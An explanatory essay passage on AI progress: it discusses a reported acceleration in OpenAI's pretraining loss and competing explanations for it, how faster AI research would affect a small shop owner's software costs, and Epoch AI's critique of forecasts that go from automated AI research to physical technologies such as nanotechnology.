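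Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models but left an internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year before February 2026 and by about 17 per cent a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, would have suggested a slowdown.

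This does not mean that models are learning to program seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while agents became far better at programming. Most of the gain came from later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and made the same point about reinforcement learning.

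The cause of OpenAI's change is also uncertain. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that human researchers were mostly responsible. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. A backlog of human ideas and unused computing power would produce a sudden improvement without any feedback from AI. Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss created the bend in the curve. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited.

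If the backlog explanation is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas strong feedback from AI would keep the pace high or raise it. OpenAI's record covers less than a year since the change, which is too short to tell which explanation is right.

### What faster research would do for the shop owner

Cheaper computation would make little difference for small programs. The price of a fixed level of ability has been falling about 13-fold a year, so the $24 change to the stock program would cost about $1.85 a year from now. If prices fell twice as fast, they would drop as much in one year as they now do in two, or 169-fold (13 × 13), and the same change would cost 14 cents, saving the owner an extra $1.71.

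More capable agents would matter more to her. If agents were four years away from testing her program thoroughly and connecting it to the supplier's website without help, doubling the pace of research would cut the wait to two years. That could save her many hours of paid work. However, METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on vaguer ones, such as deciding what to test her program for.

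Even with faster AI research, she would still have to decide on her refund rules. Faster research would not by itself shorten the payment company's approval process or her trial with real customers.

Machines that handle physical things also depend on other kinds of research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises forecasts that go straight from automated AI research to technologies such as molecular nanotechnology. One example is Cotra's prediction that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop such technologies within a year or two. Epoch AI finds rapid improvement in AI quite plausible, but argues that forecasters have hardly studied how hard each technology is to develop. It recommends defining one technology precisely, stating what the AI can do and how much of it there is, and then estimating the time and resources development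 would take.

Suppose engineers need a year to develop a robot gripper that handles most small parts, spending three months on design and programming and nine months on building and testing prototypes. AI that did the design and programming ten times as fast would shorten the year to about nine months and nine days. It could save much more time if it found a design that needed fewer prototypes, or if the company could afford to test many at once. An estimate of the time saved therefore has to include the number of physical trials and how many can run at the same time.

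Epoch AI cites an estimate by Damon Binder that a simple solar power system, built by an economy with plentiful robot labour, could double in size within weeks. Epoch AI knew of no other public estimate that combined a detailed engineering plan with explicit assumptions about AI.

Epoch AI argues that what a weaker AI could do sets a minimum for what a more intelligent one could do. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop nanotechnology in a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. Epoch AI offers this as a reply to the common objection that nobody can predict what an AI far more intelligent than people would invent. The argument doesn't set a maximum, because smarter AIs might do things that expert-level ones could not.

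An estimate for Drexler's genie machine would have to cover building the first assembler as well as producing the designs it would follow. Faster AI research could supply huge numbers of designers, but they would still have to build that first assembler with today's much cruder tools.
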